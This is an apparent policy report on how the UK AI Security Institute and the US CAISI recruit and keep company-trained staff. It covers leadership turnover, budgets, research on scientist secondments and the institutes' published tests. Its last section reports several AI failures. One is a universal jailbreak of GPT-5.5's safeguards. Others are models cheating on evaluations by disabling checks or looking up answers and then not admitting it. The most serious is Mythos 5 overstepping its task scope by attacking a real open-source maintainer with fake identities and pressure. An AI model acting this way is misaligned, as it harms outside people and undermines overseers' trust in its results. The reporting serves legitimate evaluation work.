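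None of these three came from an AI company. AISI seems to have settled on having people who know government run the organisation and people who know the technology run the research. This may help it keep researchers, because those who take a large pay cut to study AI risk probably don't want to spend their time on budgets and ministerial briefings.

The institute has also survived political change. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created it and lost power in July 2024. The new Labour government changed its name and narrowed its remit, but kept the staff who led its technical work. Leung became an adviser to the prime minister, Keir Starmer. UKTN noted that the government has scrapped the department that originally housed the institute but kept the institute open.

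### CAISI's first recruits and the cuts of 2025

CAISI started out with a similar plan. In April 2024 the Commerce Department named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at what was then the US AI Safety Institute. Christiano had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI and helped develop the technique of training models on human judgements of their answers. He had left OpenAI about three years earlier, so his inside knowledge was no longer current, but he had since founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team tested companies' models from outside and later became METR.

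A month earlier, VentureBeat had reported, citing unnamed sources, that some NIST staff objected to his appointment because of his links to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI.

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, oversaw its first testing agreements. She left in early February 2025, a year after her appointment and about two weeks after President Trump took office (Insurance Journal, 2025). NIST's director had already left, so neither body had permanent leadership.

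Later that month Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 NIST employees, or roughly one in seven. According to Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, the targets were people still on probation, which typically lasts a year in US agencies. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was new.

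Probationary staff have fewer protections against dismissal, so they are easier to remove when an administration wants to cut jobs quickly. But recent arrivals are the people most likely to have current knowledge of AI companies. Someone who comes for two years would spend half of that time on probation, so an agency that recruits for short tours will always have a large share of its experts in that position.

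The report described a plan, and the 500 dismissals may not all have happened, but the institute did shrink. A 2025 Lawfare commentary found its reduced capacity less surprising than the losses elsewhere in NIST, because the Biden administration had created the institute to pursue its own approach to AI, which focused on reducing risks. The Trump administration had little reason to protect the institute until it gave it a new name and purpose in June 2025.

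### CAISI's budget and its closed door

CAISI has far less money than AISI, but some comparisons exaggerate the gap. The New York Times compared £360 million of British government backing with CAISI's budget for 2026 alone. The British figure seems to cover several years, because it is more than five times AISI's annual funding.

A budget of $10 million would pay about 50 people $195,000 each, with nothing left for computing, travel or outside experts. CAISI can borrow some of these from elsewhere in government, but it can't grow to AISI's size on that budget.

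Congress may give the centre more money. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would formally authorise the centre, with funding of $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. That is slightly more than AISI's annual funding of about $88 million, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill. Obernolte has also called for making the centre a permanent part of NIST in law. That could matter as much to recruits as the money, because an administration can reorganise a body much more easily if no statute requires it to exist.

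CAISI's location may give it an advantage over AISI in hiring. It has offices in Washington and in downtown San Francisco, close to OpenAI and Anthropic. Work is mostly in person, but engineers at those companies could join the San Francisco office without moving. However, CAISI employees must be US citizens, which excludes many researchers at American AI companies. AISI hired Davies, an American, to lead its red team, but this rule would prevent CAISI from hiring a British researcher for the same job.

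In autumn 2026 CAISSI was not hiring citizens either. Its careers page, updated on 30 September, lists six teams and marks all of them as not hiring. They include the Frontier Assessment team, which works with AI companies on pre-deployment testing and would probably benefit most from a recruit with company experience. The centre had been recruiting as recently as December 2025.

One of the six teams, Applied Systems, also takes people through the National Research Council's Research Associateship Program, which places scientists in federal laboratories to do research. The National Academies run the program, with application rounds in February and August. It is a reasonable way to bring in someone with a recent doctorate, but it isn't designed for people in the middle of a career at an AI company.

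The page gives no reason for the pause. The centre may have filled its posts, run out of money or been waiting for a permanent director. It could still receive people from elsewhere in government or through the guest researcher scheme. If the pause lasts, it will quickly affect an institute whose experts serve short terms. If everyone were on a two-year term and start dates were spread evenly, half of the staff would leave within a year and nobody would replace them.

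### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, an AI researcher, to run CAISI. He had worked at OpenAI, where he studied how weaker overseers can supervise stronger models, and had been a member of Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024. He would have brought very recent inside knowledge of a leading company.

He would also have come from Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk to national security", and the dispute went to court. Axios reported that the National Security Agency was nonetheless using Anthropic's new Mythos Preview model.

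Burns lasted four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, which attributed his removal to his ties to Anthropic. There are two accounts of why he left:

- The Commerce Department's account appeared on 23 April in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Citing people familiar with the matter, whom she did not name, Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had picked Burns and then selected Chris Fall while Burns was still going through onboarding. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.
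- The Washington Post reported that Burns had been asked to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a summary in MeriTalk, which covers government technology.

The accounts are compatible on timing, since new officials often do their onboarding in their first days, but they differ on the reason. The department never publicly gave Burns's former employer as the cause, though it gave no other specific reason either. The Post's explanation fits the state of relations between the administration and Anthropic. If it is correct, the Commerce Department and the White House had not discussed Burns's former employer, even though it was listed on Burns's public LinkedIn profile.

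Burns had reportedly given up Anthropic shares. If so, he had dealt with the most obvious financial conflict of interest, and the objection was to something he could not change. The administration could still have made a reasonable case against him. He might have had to stay out of decisions about Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the centre tests most, and a government in litigation with a company may reasonably hesitate to put one of its recent employees in charge of assessing it. But Commerce presumably knew this when it chose him, and it did not make that case publicly.

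Fall, his replacement, had experience running public science but apparently none inside an AI company. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office, and spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government.

Fall resigned in July 2026, three months after his appointment. Axios quoted an unnamed Commerce official as saying that the appointment had always been temporary. But when the department announced Fall as the centre's "next Director" in April, it praised the scientific leadership he would bring and did not describe the job as temporary. The department confirmed his exit to CyberScoop without explaining the circumstances.

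Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. In the letter, which the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published, he put four questions and asked for answers by 1 September:

1. What justified the reported removals of Burns and Fall, the deletion of documents about testing agreements with companies, and the block on publishing assessments of models?
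2. How would the department respond to security weaknesses in Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and prevent similar incidents?
3. How would it measure and reduce the risks from Chinese models that anyone can download while CAISI had no permanent director?
4. Would CAISI test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship?

Khanna's letter describes both men as victims of the White House, but it relies on press reports, so it adds little independent evidence about why they left. It does show that the turnover had become a concern in Congress. Concern about how the centre was being treated came from both parties. In June, Republican Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) had raised the reported order to stop publishing test findings.

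### Who leads CAISI now

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director when Fall left, and apparently still held the role in early December 2026. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had been sworn in at NIST only on 30 June. In July the Commerce Department said that he had been reviewing candidates and that it expected to announce a permanent director within weeks.

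His authority over the centre may be limited. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Information relied on unnamed officials. One, at the Commerce Department, said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help run the centre. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with Commerce.

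Six months before the report would be around April, when Burns arrived and left. Budd also addressed his June letter to Kratsios and Cairncross rather than to Lutnick or NIST, which fits the claim that the first two already had a say in the centre. If the move goes ahead, the three officials will stay in government, but the testing centre will lose some of its most senior people.

### Stability and recruitment

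CAISI has had difficulties even though some American AI researchers are willing to work for the government. Burns was prepared to leave Anthropic for a public salary while the administration was in open conflict with the company, and Christiano had taken a similar step under Biden. Both institutes could attract such people, but AISI gave its recruits a more stable place to work.

Other differences between the two institutes probably matter too. AISI has far more money, can hire foreigners, and is in the same city as Google DeepMind's headquarters, where it competes with fewer employers than an institute in San Francisco would. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of political stability from that of money. The collapse of the Burns appointment, which had nothing to do with money, is the clearest evidence that politics matters.

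Political risk also raises the cost of leaving a company for government. In a hypothetical case, an engineer forfeits $1 million in unvested shares by resigning to take a two-year government post, which comes to about $42,000 for each month of service. If the engineer sees a one-in-three chance of being pushed out after three months, the expected length of service falls from 24 months to 17, and the cost rises to about $59,000 a month. Because the engineer gives up the shares before having a chance to do useful work, anything that might cut the job short makes the move less worthwhile.

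Higher salaries would only partly make up for this. If Irving is typical, people accept the pay cut because they expect to influence decisions and inform the public. An institute that can't publish its findings, or whose director may be gone within a week, gives them less chance to do either. The risk is also greater for people from some companies than others. If a background at Anthropic rules someone out, CAISI can no longer hire from one of the few firms that have built the most advanced models, and staff at other companies may wonder whether their employer will be next to fall out of favour.

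This could make leave and secondment more appealing than resignation, because the person has a job to return to if the politics change. Dismissal would do less harm to an engineer on leave from a Tech Force partner than it did to Burns, though the engineer would have to stay out of tests of the partner's models.

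## Does moving a person move the knowledge?

An engineer from an AI company can diagnose models for a testing institute, but that help ends when the engineer leaves. The engineer can also teach the institute's permanent staff, who keep the skill. An institute that relies on two-year postings needs that teaching to work, or it loses the skill each time an engineer leaves.

Researchers have measured this kind of learning among university scientists and corporate inventors. None of the studies covered AI companies or the institutes that test their models, so applying the findings to AI requires inference. Unlike Collins's laser study, these studies include a comparison with similar people who had no contact with the person who moved.

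### The rotator programme

The best evidence on secondment comes from the rotators at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American research in every field except medicine. Most are academics who serve as programme directors. According to Middleton's *Stepping into NSF* (2022), they find at least three independent reviewers for each proposal, run the panels that discuss the proposals, and recommend which to fund. Rotators typically make up about a quarter of NSF's scientific staff.

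Most NSF rotators stay for one or two years, and according to NSF's *Rotator Program* page they can bring new insights back to their home university. NSF helps them stay in touch with home by letting them spend up to a day a week on their own research and paying for up to 12 trips home a year. During the posting, they generally can't apply for new NSF grants or handle proposals from recent collaborators.

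A rotator therefore sees from the inside how NSF chooses among roughly 40,000 proposals a year. That knowledge would be valuable to a university colleague who has never won an NSF grant, and researchers can use grant income to measure whether the knowledge reaches the colleague.

### What happened to the rotators' colleagues

Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein (2019), in *Learning by Seconding*, compared scientists whose colleague had returned from a posting at NSF with similar scientists who had no such colleague. They got a list of these rotators through a freedom of information request and focused on those who had served for up to two years between 2004 and 2009, so that they could follow the colleagues for five years before and after the posting. Their final sample was 37 rotators whose departments had published enough career information to use.

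Departments that send people to NSF may differ from those that don't, so the study matched each rotator's department with others in the same field, of similar size and with a similar average research record, mainly at universities with similar international rankings. Within those departments, it matched the rotator's colleagues with similar scientists, sorting people into bands on each characteristic because hardly any two scientists match exactly. It excluded everyone who had received NSF money in the previous five years, on the grounds that they had less to learn. This left 101 colleagues of rotators and 330 comparison scientists.

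They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. In an invented example, rotators' colleagues go from $50,000 to $120,000 in grants, a gain of $70,000, while the comparison scientists go from $60,000 to $90,000, a gain of $30,000. The estimated effect of the rotator is the difference between those gains, $40,000. The method removes any lasting gap between the groups and any trend that affects both. In this study everyone started from zero, because the sample excluded recent grant winners, so the calculation comes close to comparing what the groups raised afterwards.

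In the five years after the rotator came back, the colleagues raised an average of $201,505 each from NSF, while the comparison scientists raised $69,169. After adjusting for career stage, publications and other differences, the estimated effect was $138,367 per colleague. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $46,000 to $230,000, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. Other comparison groups and samples gave estimates between about $93,000 and $163,000.

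Part of the gain may have arisen because some rotators' departments were already better at winning NSF money. Rotators themselves had usually won more of it than comparable scientists. Colleagues in such departments who had gone five years without a grant might have recovered faster than scientists elsewhere, even without a rotator. Matching departments on their earlier NSF funding lowered the estimate to about $112,000, so this difference between departments probably accounts for a modest part of the effect at most.

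### What the rotators passed on

The authors also interviewed ten rotators and 15 scientists from departments that had one. They concluded that the rotators had helped in three ways:

- **Focusing:** They directed colleagues towards topics and programmes that NSF wanted to fund, including some that the colleagues hadn't heard of.
- **Framing:** They read drafts and suggested how to present an idea so that reviewers would see its value.
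- **Formatting:** They explained the application process and what the instructions meant.

Six of the ten interviewees without earlier NSF funding named the rotator as a valuable source of help. All five who already had funding said they hadn't needed much help. The money mostly arrived in the second and third years after the rotator's return, which fits interviewees' accounts of getting help with applications in the second and third funding rounds.

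The gain was largest among colleagues who worked on the same topics as the rotator. The authors compared the ten most frequent keywords in each person's papers, and each keyword in common added about $238,000 to the estimated gain. A colleague with no keywords in common gained an estimated $95,000, but that figure could be due to chance. Most colleagues shared none, so the keyword result is based on relatively few people. Each extra year the rotator had spent at the university before the posting also added about $12,000.

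Some of what the rotators passed on was information a memo could convey, such as which programme has money this year. Judging whether a reviewer will find an argument convincing is closer to tacit knowledge, and to the skill of working out why a model failed a test. The study measured grant income, which doesn't separate the effects of these two kinds of knowledge.

The authors think the rotators' colleagues wrote better proposals, because they found no increase in the number of grants won and no sign that the grants were unusually large. It is hard to see how both findings can be true, because the colleagues raised almost three times as much as the comparison scientists, and income is the number of grants multiplied by their average size. The authors didn't publish the test on the number of grants, and their test on size compared the whole sample with NSF grants in general instead of comparing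 the two groups with each other.

### Was it favouritism?

The colleagues might also have done well because of favouritism. A returned rotator could lobby friends at NSF, or NSF staff could favour a department they had come to know. Kolympiris et al. looked for signs of this in several ways.

If NSF were favouring the department, colleagues who already held NSF grants should have gained as well. Their estimated gain was around $800,000, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against favouritism, because nine scientists with more than $10 million each distorted the results and made the margin of error very large.

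If favouritism had helped rotators' colleagues win grants, those grants should also have led to weaker research, and the evidence on this is better. Grants that the colleagues won in 2009 produced an average of 6.0 publications and 95 citations, compared with 6.8 and 97 for grants won by scientists in departments without a rotator. Neither difference was statistically significant. None of the colleagues had won a grant or written a paper with the rotator, which makes it unlikely that rotators were writing the proposals for them.

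The authors also looked at the few rotators who moved to a different university after NSF. Funding for their old colleagues stayed flat, at $108,500 before and $107,502 after, while average funding for their new colleagues rose from $54,577 to $101,747. The authors read this as evidence against favouritism, since rotators with influence at NSF could have used it to help their old friends. But rotators might just as easily have used it to help their new departments, so the result doesn't settle the question. The authors were also cautious because the group was small and these rotators may have left on poor terms.

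Overall, learning explains the results better than favouritism does, mainly because the research that came out of the grants was just as good.

### Newly hired professors

Hoenen and Kolympiris, in *The value of insiders as mentors*, studied people at the start of their careers, who had more to learn. They followed 210 new assistant professors in 64 departments whose rotators returned between 2009 and 2011, and compared them with three other groups of new professors. They used the first group, who worked in the same departments but never overlapped with the returned rotator, to test whether the department itself explained the gain. The second group had studied under the same PhD supervisors, so they had similar training and ability. The third worked in similar departments at the same universities, so they had the same employer and the same support with grants.

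| Comparison group | Number of people | Extra NSF funding in the two years after the rotator's return |
|---|---|---|
| Same department, no overlap with the returned rotator | 25 | About $205,000 |
| Same PhD supervisor, department without a rotator | 104 | About $119,000 |
| Same university, similar department without a rotator | 60 | About $158,000 |

The headline figure of about $200,000 comes from the smallest comparison group. The estimates from the other two groups are smaller, but still large for someone in a first faculty job. The rotators seem to have helped especially with modest grants. In the year after the rotator's return, a new professor's chance of winning a grant of more than $50,000 was about 21 percentage points higher. The increase was nine points for grants above $500,000, and the study found no effect for grants above $1 million.

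The new professors' gains may also have depended on how helpful the rotator was. The researchers scored each rotator's helpfulness from the acknowledgements in dissertations the rotator had supervised. New professors whose rotator scored in the top tenth raised an average of $1.14 million over five years, compared with $684,000 for the rest. An institute choosing between two equally skilled engineers might reasonably pick the one whom junior colleagues thank most warmly.

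The effect had disappeared by the fourth year after the rotator's return. People who joined a department in the year the rotator came back raised about $130,000 the year after they joined, compared with about $70,000 for people who joined a year later. New professors who had already won a grant may have been too busy with the research to apply for another. The rotators' knowledge may also have gone out of date as NSF's priorities changed. The effect also faded in engineering, computer science, mathematics and physics, where scientists need a steady flow of grants, and this counts against the first explanation. The authors could not separate the two explanations with their data.

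### The organisation that learned was the lender

Both studies measured learning at the universities that lent the scientists out, but not what NSF learned from its rotators. Middleton credits rotators with bringing fresh ideas and keeping the agency from getting stuck in one direction, but also reports that critics complain about a lack of evaluation.

When an AI company seconds an engineer to a testing institute, the company is the lender, which suggests that it is better placed than the institute to learn from the secondment. No study has shown this for AI, but the reasons Kolympiris and colleagues give for the universities' gains would apply. A returning employee brings back knowledge that nobody else there has, and shares it with people who already know and trust them. An engineer returning from CAISI would know which abilities worry the testers, what kind of evidence convinces them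 and how an evaluation proceeds. These correspond closely to focusing, framing and formatting.

Companies can learn even from people who leave for good. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, found that semiconductor firms that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the firms those employees joined, apparently because former colleagues kept talking.

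The institute is in a weaker position because it is learning from a newcomer, who has no history with the permanent staff, may not know whom to tell about a useful trick, and will leave in a year or two. The rotator data are consistent with this. A model that lets the effect vary with the rotator's years at the home university implied no detectable gain from a rotator with no years there. That is an extrapolation, since the average rotator had been at the university for about 17 years.

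The rotators who changed universities are evidence on the other side. After they arrived, their new colleagues' funding nearly doubled. This suggests that a newcomer with rare and useful knowledge can pass it on, although there was no comparison group and the funding might have risen anyway.

If a government mainly wants its own staff to learn, the rotator studies suggest sending them to the companies. An AISI tester who came back after 18 months on a company's evaluation team would be like a rotator returning to a university. NIST's research agreements already allow something similar where the company consents. But rotators learned a lot because NSF gave them a real job at the centre of its work. A company might keep a government visitor away from its training methods and unreleased models, and the visitor would have much less to bring back.

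### What employers learn from the people they hire

A separate body of research on "learning by hiring", in which employers gain expertise by recruiting people from other firms, bears more directly on what a testing institute could expect.

*Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) tracked inventors through their patents. A patent names its inventor and usually the firm that owns it, so an inventor's successive patents can reveal a change of employer. Patents also cite earlier patents, so citations can show when the new employer built on the recruit's old ideas. The study paired patents from the 1980s whose inventors later moved with similar patents whose inventors stayed put, then compared how often the hiring firm cited each one before and after the move.

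An earlier version of *Recruiting for Ideas* found that the hiring firm's use of the recruit's earlier ideas rose by about 202%. The published version (2011) puts the rise at 219%. The starting point was very low, at 0.014 citations per patent per year, because a given firm rarely cites a given patent. Looking only at citations after the move would have given a rise of 484%, because firms tend to hire people whose work they already use.

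A more closely matched sample of 2,543 pairs shows who was doing the citing. The recruits themselves accounted for about 46% of the increase, because they went on developing their own ideas at the new firm. People who had previously shared a patent with the recruit accounted for about 22%, and everyone else in the firm for only 32%. The recruits' share shrank very slowly, and eight years after they arrived they were still responsible for more than a third of the citations.

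Singh and Agrawal are careful about cause and effect, because a firm might hire an inventor when it was already moving into that field and would have used the ideas without the hire. Citations are also an imperfect record of who learned what, since patent examiners add some of them.

If a testing institute learned in the same way, close to half of what it gained from an engineer would leave with the engineer, and much of the rest would stay with a few close collaborators. This comparison may be too pessimistic, because inventors have an obvious reason to keep developing their own inventions, while their new colleagues have other projects. The institute's permanent staff have to read transcripts whether or not a company engineer is there, so a better way of reading them is useful to all of them. But the inventors had much longer to influence their colleagues than a two-year secondee would.

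Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, looked at when hiring works best. They studied the patents of engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones, and found that knowledge was more likely to transfer under three conditions:

1. The hiring firm was less tied to its own past work.
2. The engineer's expertise was distant from the firm's existing expertise.
3. The engineer worked outside the firm's core technologies.

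Testing institutes meet the first condition fairly well. AISI and CAISI are both about three years old and have had little time to develop fixed routines. Whether they meet the second depends on the team. Experience of training a large model has little in common with what career measurement scientists at NIST know, but AISI already has senior people who have done similar research.

They probably don't meet the third. The institutes would want an engineer for model testing, which is their core work, and permanent staff there have their own tools and habits. According to Esade's *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge*, an organisation whose ways of working fit together closely can become attached to them, and its employees may be reluctant to change them when a new hire suggests something different. An engineer who thinks a team's standard test underrates models may have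 to persuade the people who built it.

In the rotator studies, colleagues who worked on the same topics as the rotator gained the most. That is compatible with these results if people learn best from somebody who shares their subject and has had experiences they haven't. A chemist back from NSF, for example, had sat on the panels that judged chemistry proposals. For a testing institute, that would mean pairing a company's evaluation or training engineer with permanent staff who already know machine learning. Civil servants who work on policy would probably learn much less from the same engineer.

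### Length of stay

Kolympiris and colleagues compared shorter and longer postings at NSF. Rotators who served less than 16 months brought their colleagues an estimated gain of about $18,000, which was indistinguishable from zero, while those who stayed longer brought a gain of about $245,000. Chance alone doesn't easily explain the difference, but the comparison split only 37 rotators into two groups, and people who choose a longer posting may also be keener to learn or to teach.

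This result is about how much rotators learned at NSF and took home, so applied directly to AI, it means that a longer secondment would teach the company more. An institute also has reason to want a long stay, because the rotators' colleagues mostly benefited after about a year of contact, and Singh and Agrawal found that ideas spread slowly beyond a recruit. A six-month secondee might spend the first weeks learning the institute's tools and security rules, help with two or three evaluations, and leave before the permanent staff had learned much.

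A posting of 18 months to two years therefore seems a sensible minimum if the institute wants its own staff to learn. Shorter postings can still be worthwhile when it only needs a particular job done. NSF has a similar incentive to keep people, because rotators are more useful once they know the work, and it can extend their terms. However, the engineer's knowledge of current models becomes more dated during a longer stay.

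Part-time arrangements such as Industry 100 may be less effective than full-time ones, but the study by Kolympiris and colleagues doesn't establish this. They argue that sitting on outside committees is no substitute for a secondment, because many rotators had reviewed proposals for NSF before their posting, yet their colleagues' grants rose only after it. But the main sample contained only colleagues who had won no NSF money in the five years before the posting, so none of them could have shown a gain from the rotator's earlier work as a reviewer.

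### Pairing with permanent staff

Since so much of a recruit's knowledge stays with the recruit and a few collaborators, an institute should decide in advance who those collaborators will be. *Learning by hiring* (Slavova, Fosfuri and De Castro, 2016), a study of 94 chemical engineering departments in American universities, offers some guidance. New arrivals improved the performance of existing staff more when those staff had also joined fairly recently. Departments whose members worked together a lot also gained more.

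The natural partner for a secondee is therefore a permanent tester who has been at the institute for a year or two and is on a team that shares its work. AISI and CAISI have had plenty of such people because both are new. The partner also has to be likely to stay, which is harder to ensure at an institute where many staff see their own jobs as temporary.

The pair should do the same work side by side. For example, both could read the failed transcripts from an evaluation, write down separately why they think the model failed, and compare answers before rerunning any tasks. Where they disagree, the engineer has to explain a judgement that would otherwise have gone unspoken, and the rerun shows who was right. After a few months, the institute could check whether the permanent tester's diagnoses had become more accurate, which would be more direct evidence of learning than grant income or patent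 citations.

NSF divides work in a similar way. Its permanent scientists keep the institutional memory and help train the rotators, who bring recent experience from their fields. An institute made up mostly of secondees would have few permanent staff to keep that memory.

### Arriving in groups

None of these studies compared groups of recruits with people who arrived alone, so the case for bringing in several engineers at once is more speculative. The patent results offer some support, because if most of the benefit comes from recruits and their collaborators, hiring a few people who already work well together might transfer more knowledge than hiring one. Each engineer may also know a different part of how a company tests its models, and permanent staff find it harder to overrule a group that questions an established method.

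However, a group may keep to itself. Engineers who already understand one another have less need to explain their work to the permanent staff, and they could run excellent evaluations for two years without teaching anyone. If they all came from one company, they would also have to stay out of tests of that company's models, and the institute would lose the whole group's help at the same time.

Bringing in two or three engineers from different companies, with staggered start dates, would avoid most of these problems. If two engineers have two-year postings that begin a year apart, and the institute replaces each one when they leave, every newcomer overlaps for a year with someone who already knows how the institute works. Each engineer would still have a permanent partner. AISI could absorb several such people fairly easily. CAISI has more reason to spread its secondees across companies because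 it is much smaller, and three engineers from the same company could make up a large part of one of its teams.

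## What have institutes with company-trained staff been able to diagnose?

The tests that AISI and CAISI published in 2025 and 2026 are the most direct evidence of what their staff can do. Testers first have to detect a failure, such as a safeguard that stops working. It is harder to judge whether a fault in the test produced the result, and hardest to explain which part of the model's training caused the failure. The institutes detect failures well and have learned to judge their own results carefully, partly by making mistakes. Their published work on the leading companies' models does not trace failures to specific parts of training.

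### Detecting failures

AISI's red team seems to find weak safeguards easily. In spring 2026 it tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks and found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a safeguard across many different requests. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI provided for the test. The red-teaming took six hours, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

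AISI quickly found a serious weakness and OpenAI responded, but nobody outside the company confirmed that the weakness was gone. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and "report something back to us". Unless a company gives AISI the time and access to test again, AISI has to rely on that report.

In September 2025, OpenAI also said that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws harmless, but CAISI showed that an attacker could still exploit them. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI's work took ordinary cybersecurity skill as much as knowledge of AI models, and governments can recruit people with that skill from many places besides AI companies.

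AISI's most serious finding came from a hacking challenge that it ran 122 times on several models in July 2026, with internet access on and the companies' cybersecurity filters off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), a model took action against real people or organisations outside the test in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

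The activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on the 28th, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system. AISI then stopped every run within about an hour. The team relied on general network monitoring because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch an evaluation as it ran. An engineer from an AI company might have pressed for such monitoring earlier, though the companies were no better prepared, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in their own testing that summer.

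### Judging whether a result is valid

A model can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In December 2025 CAISI described a tool it had built to search its old test transcripts for this kind of cheating. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluators implemented it. Some models had looked up answers online. Others had crashed a server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it, or disabled the checks their code was supposed to pass.

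The share of transcripts in which cheating produced a false success varied a lot between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | False successes (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Security challenges | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 0.1% from looking up newer code, 0.2% from disabling checks |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Exploiting known security flaws | 4.8% |

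If a model appeared to solve 30% of the CVE-Bench tasks, a loss of 4.8 points would mean that about one in six of its successes was false. The cheating rates on the other benchmarks are too low to change a score much, but they show why CAISI warns that spot checks can miss rare behaviour. If 0.3% of transcripts contained cheating, a reviewer who read 100 at random would have a 74% chance of finding none.

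In a similar analysis, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), UK AISI found that every model it checked had tried to cheat on its hacking tests at least sometimes. Asking the models about it didn't help much, because they often failed to admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reads the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand. It believes no successful cheating has gone undetected, but it can't be certain, and it expects cheating to become harder to spot as models improve.

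AISI also has to decide what a failure means. In April 2026 it tested Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, and released the results six days after Anthropic announced the model. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level security challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

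UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in one simulated attack but failed a second, on an industrial control system. The transcripts showed that it had got stuck on the ordinary IT steps and never properly reached the industrial part, so the testers did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. They also couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Interpreting results this way is close to the diagnostic skill that governments hope to get from company engineers.

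The record on test design is more mixed. One of the hacking tests in AISI's study of cheating was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. The same kind of mistake contributed to the July incident. Some task instructions prohibited access to the network the model needed, and Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route anyway in seven of the ten runs with those instructions, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An experienced developer would normally confirm that a task is solvable before drawing conclusions from a model's behaviour on it. AISI has since added checks for this.

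The errors left doubt about whether the model or the test was at fault. AISI hadn't told the models how they could use the internet, as OpenAI pointed out in its own account. Some commentators thought evaluators shouldn't be surprised when a model they had told to hack something did so. AISI answered that a few runs went wrong even when the model had correct instructions, so the errors didn't fully explain the behaviour. It also released some of its prompts, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done for their own incidents. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, thought it fair to say that the models had exceeded their authorised scope, according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

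### Tracing a failure to training

In August AISI could not say to what extent Mythos 5 had believed the people it was attacking were simulated, but by October it had run an experiment to find out. Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle at once, so software periodically replaces the earlier text with a summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They let the model continue from there in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would be harmful and out of scope.

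After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. After all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A factual mistake therefore can't be the whole explanation, since the model gave the right answer when asked and then acted against it.

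Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. For example, it often decided that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, which many human developers also use. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

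This is an impressive diagnosis of the model's reasoning, but it does not establish what in the training caused that reasoning. The researchers suspect that training which rewarded task completion was responsible. They describe their evidence as indirect because they lacked the training information and experimental data needed for a confident explanation. This is consistent with a New York Times report in May that AISI's researchers are not told how the leading models are trained.

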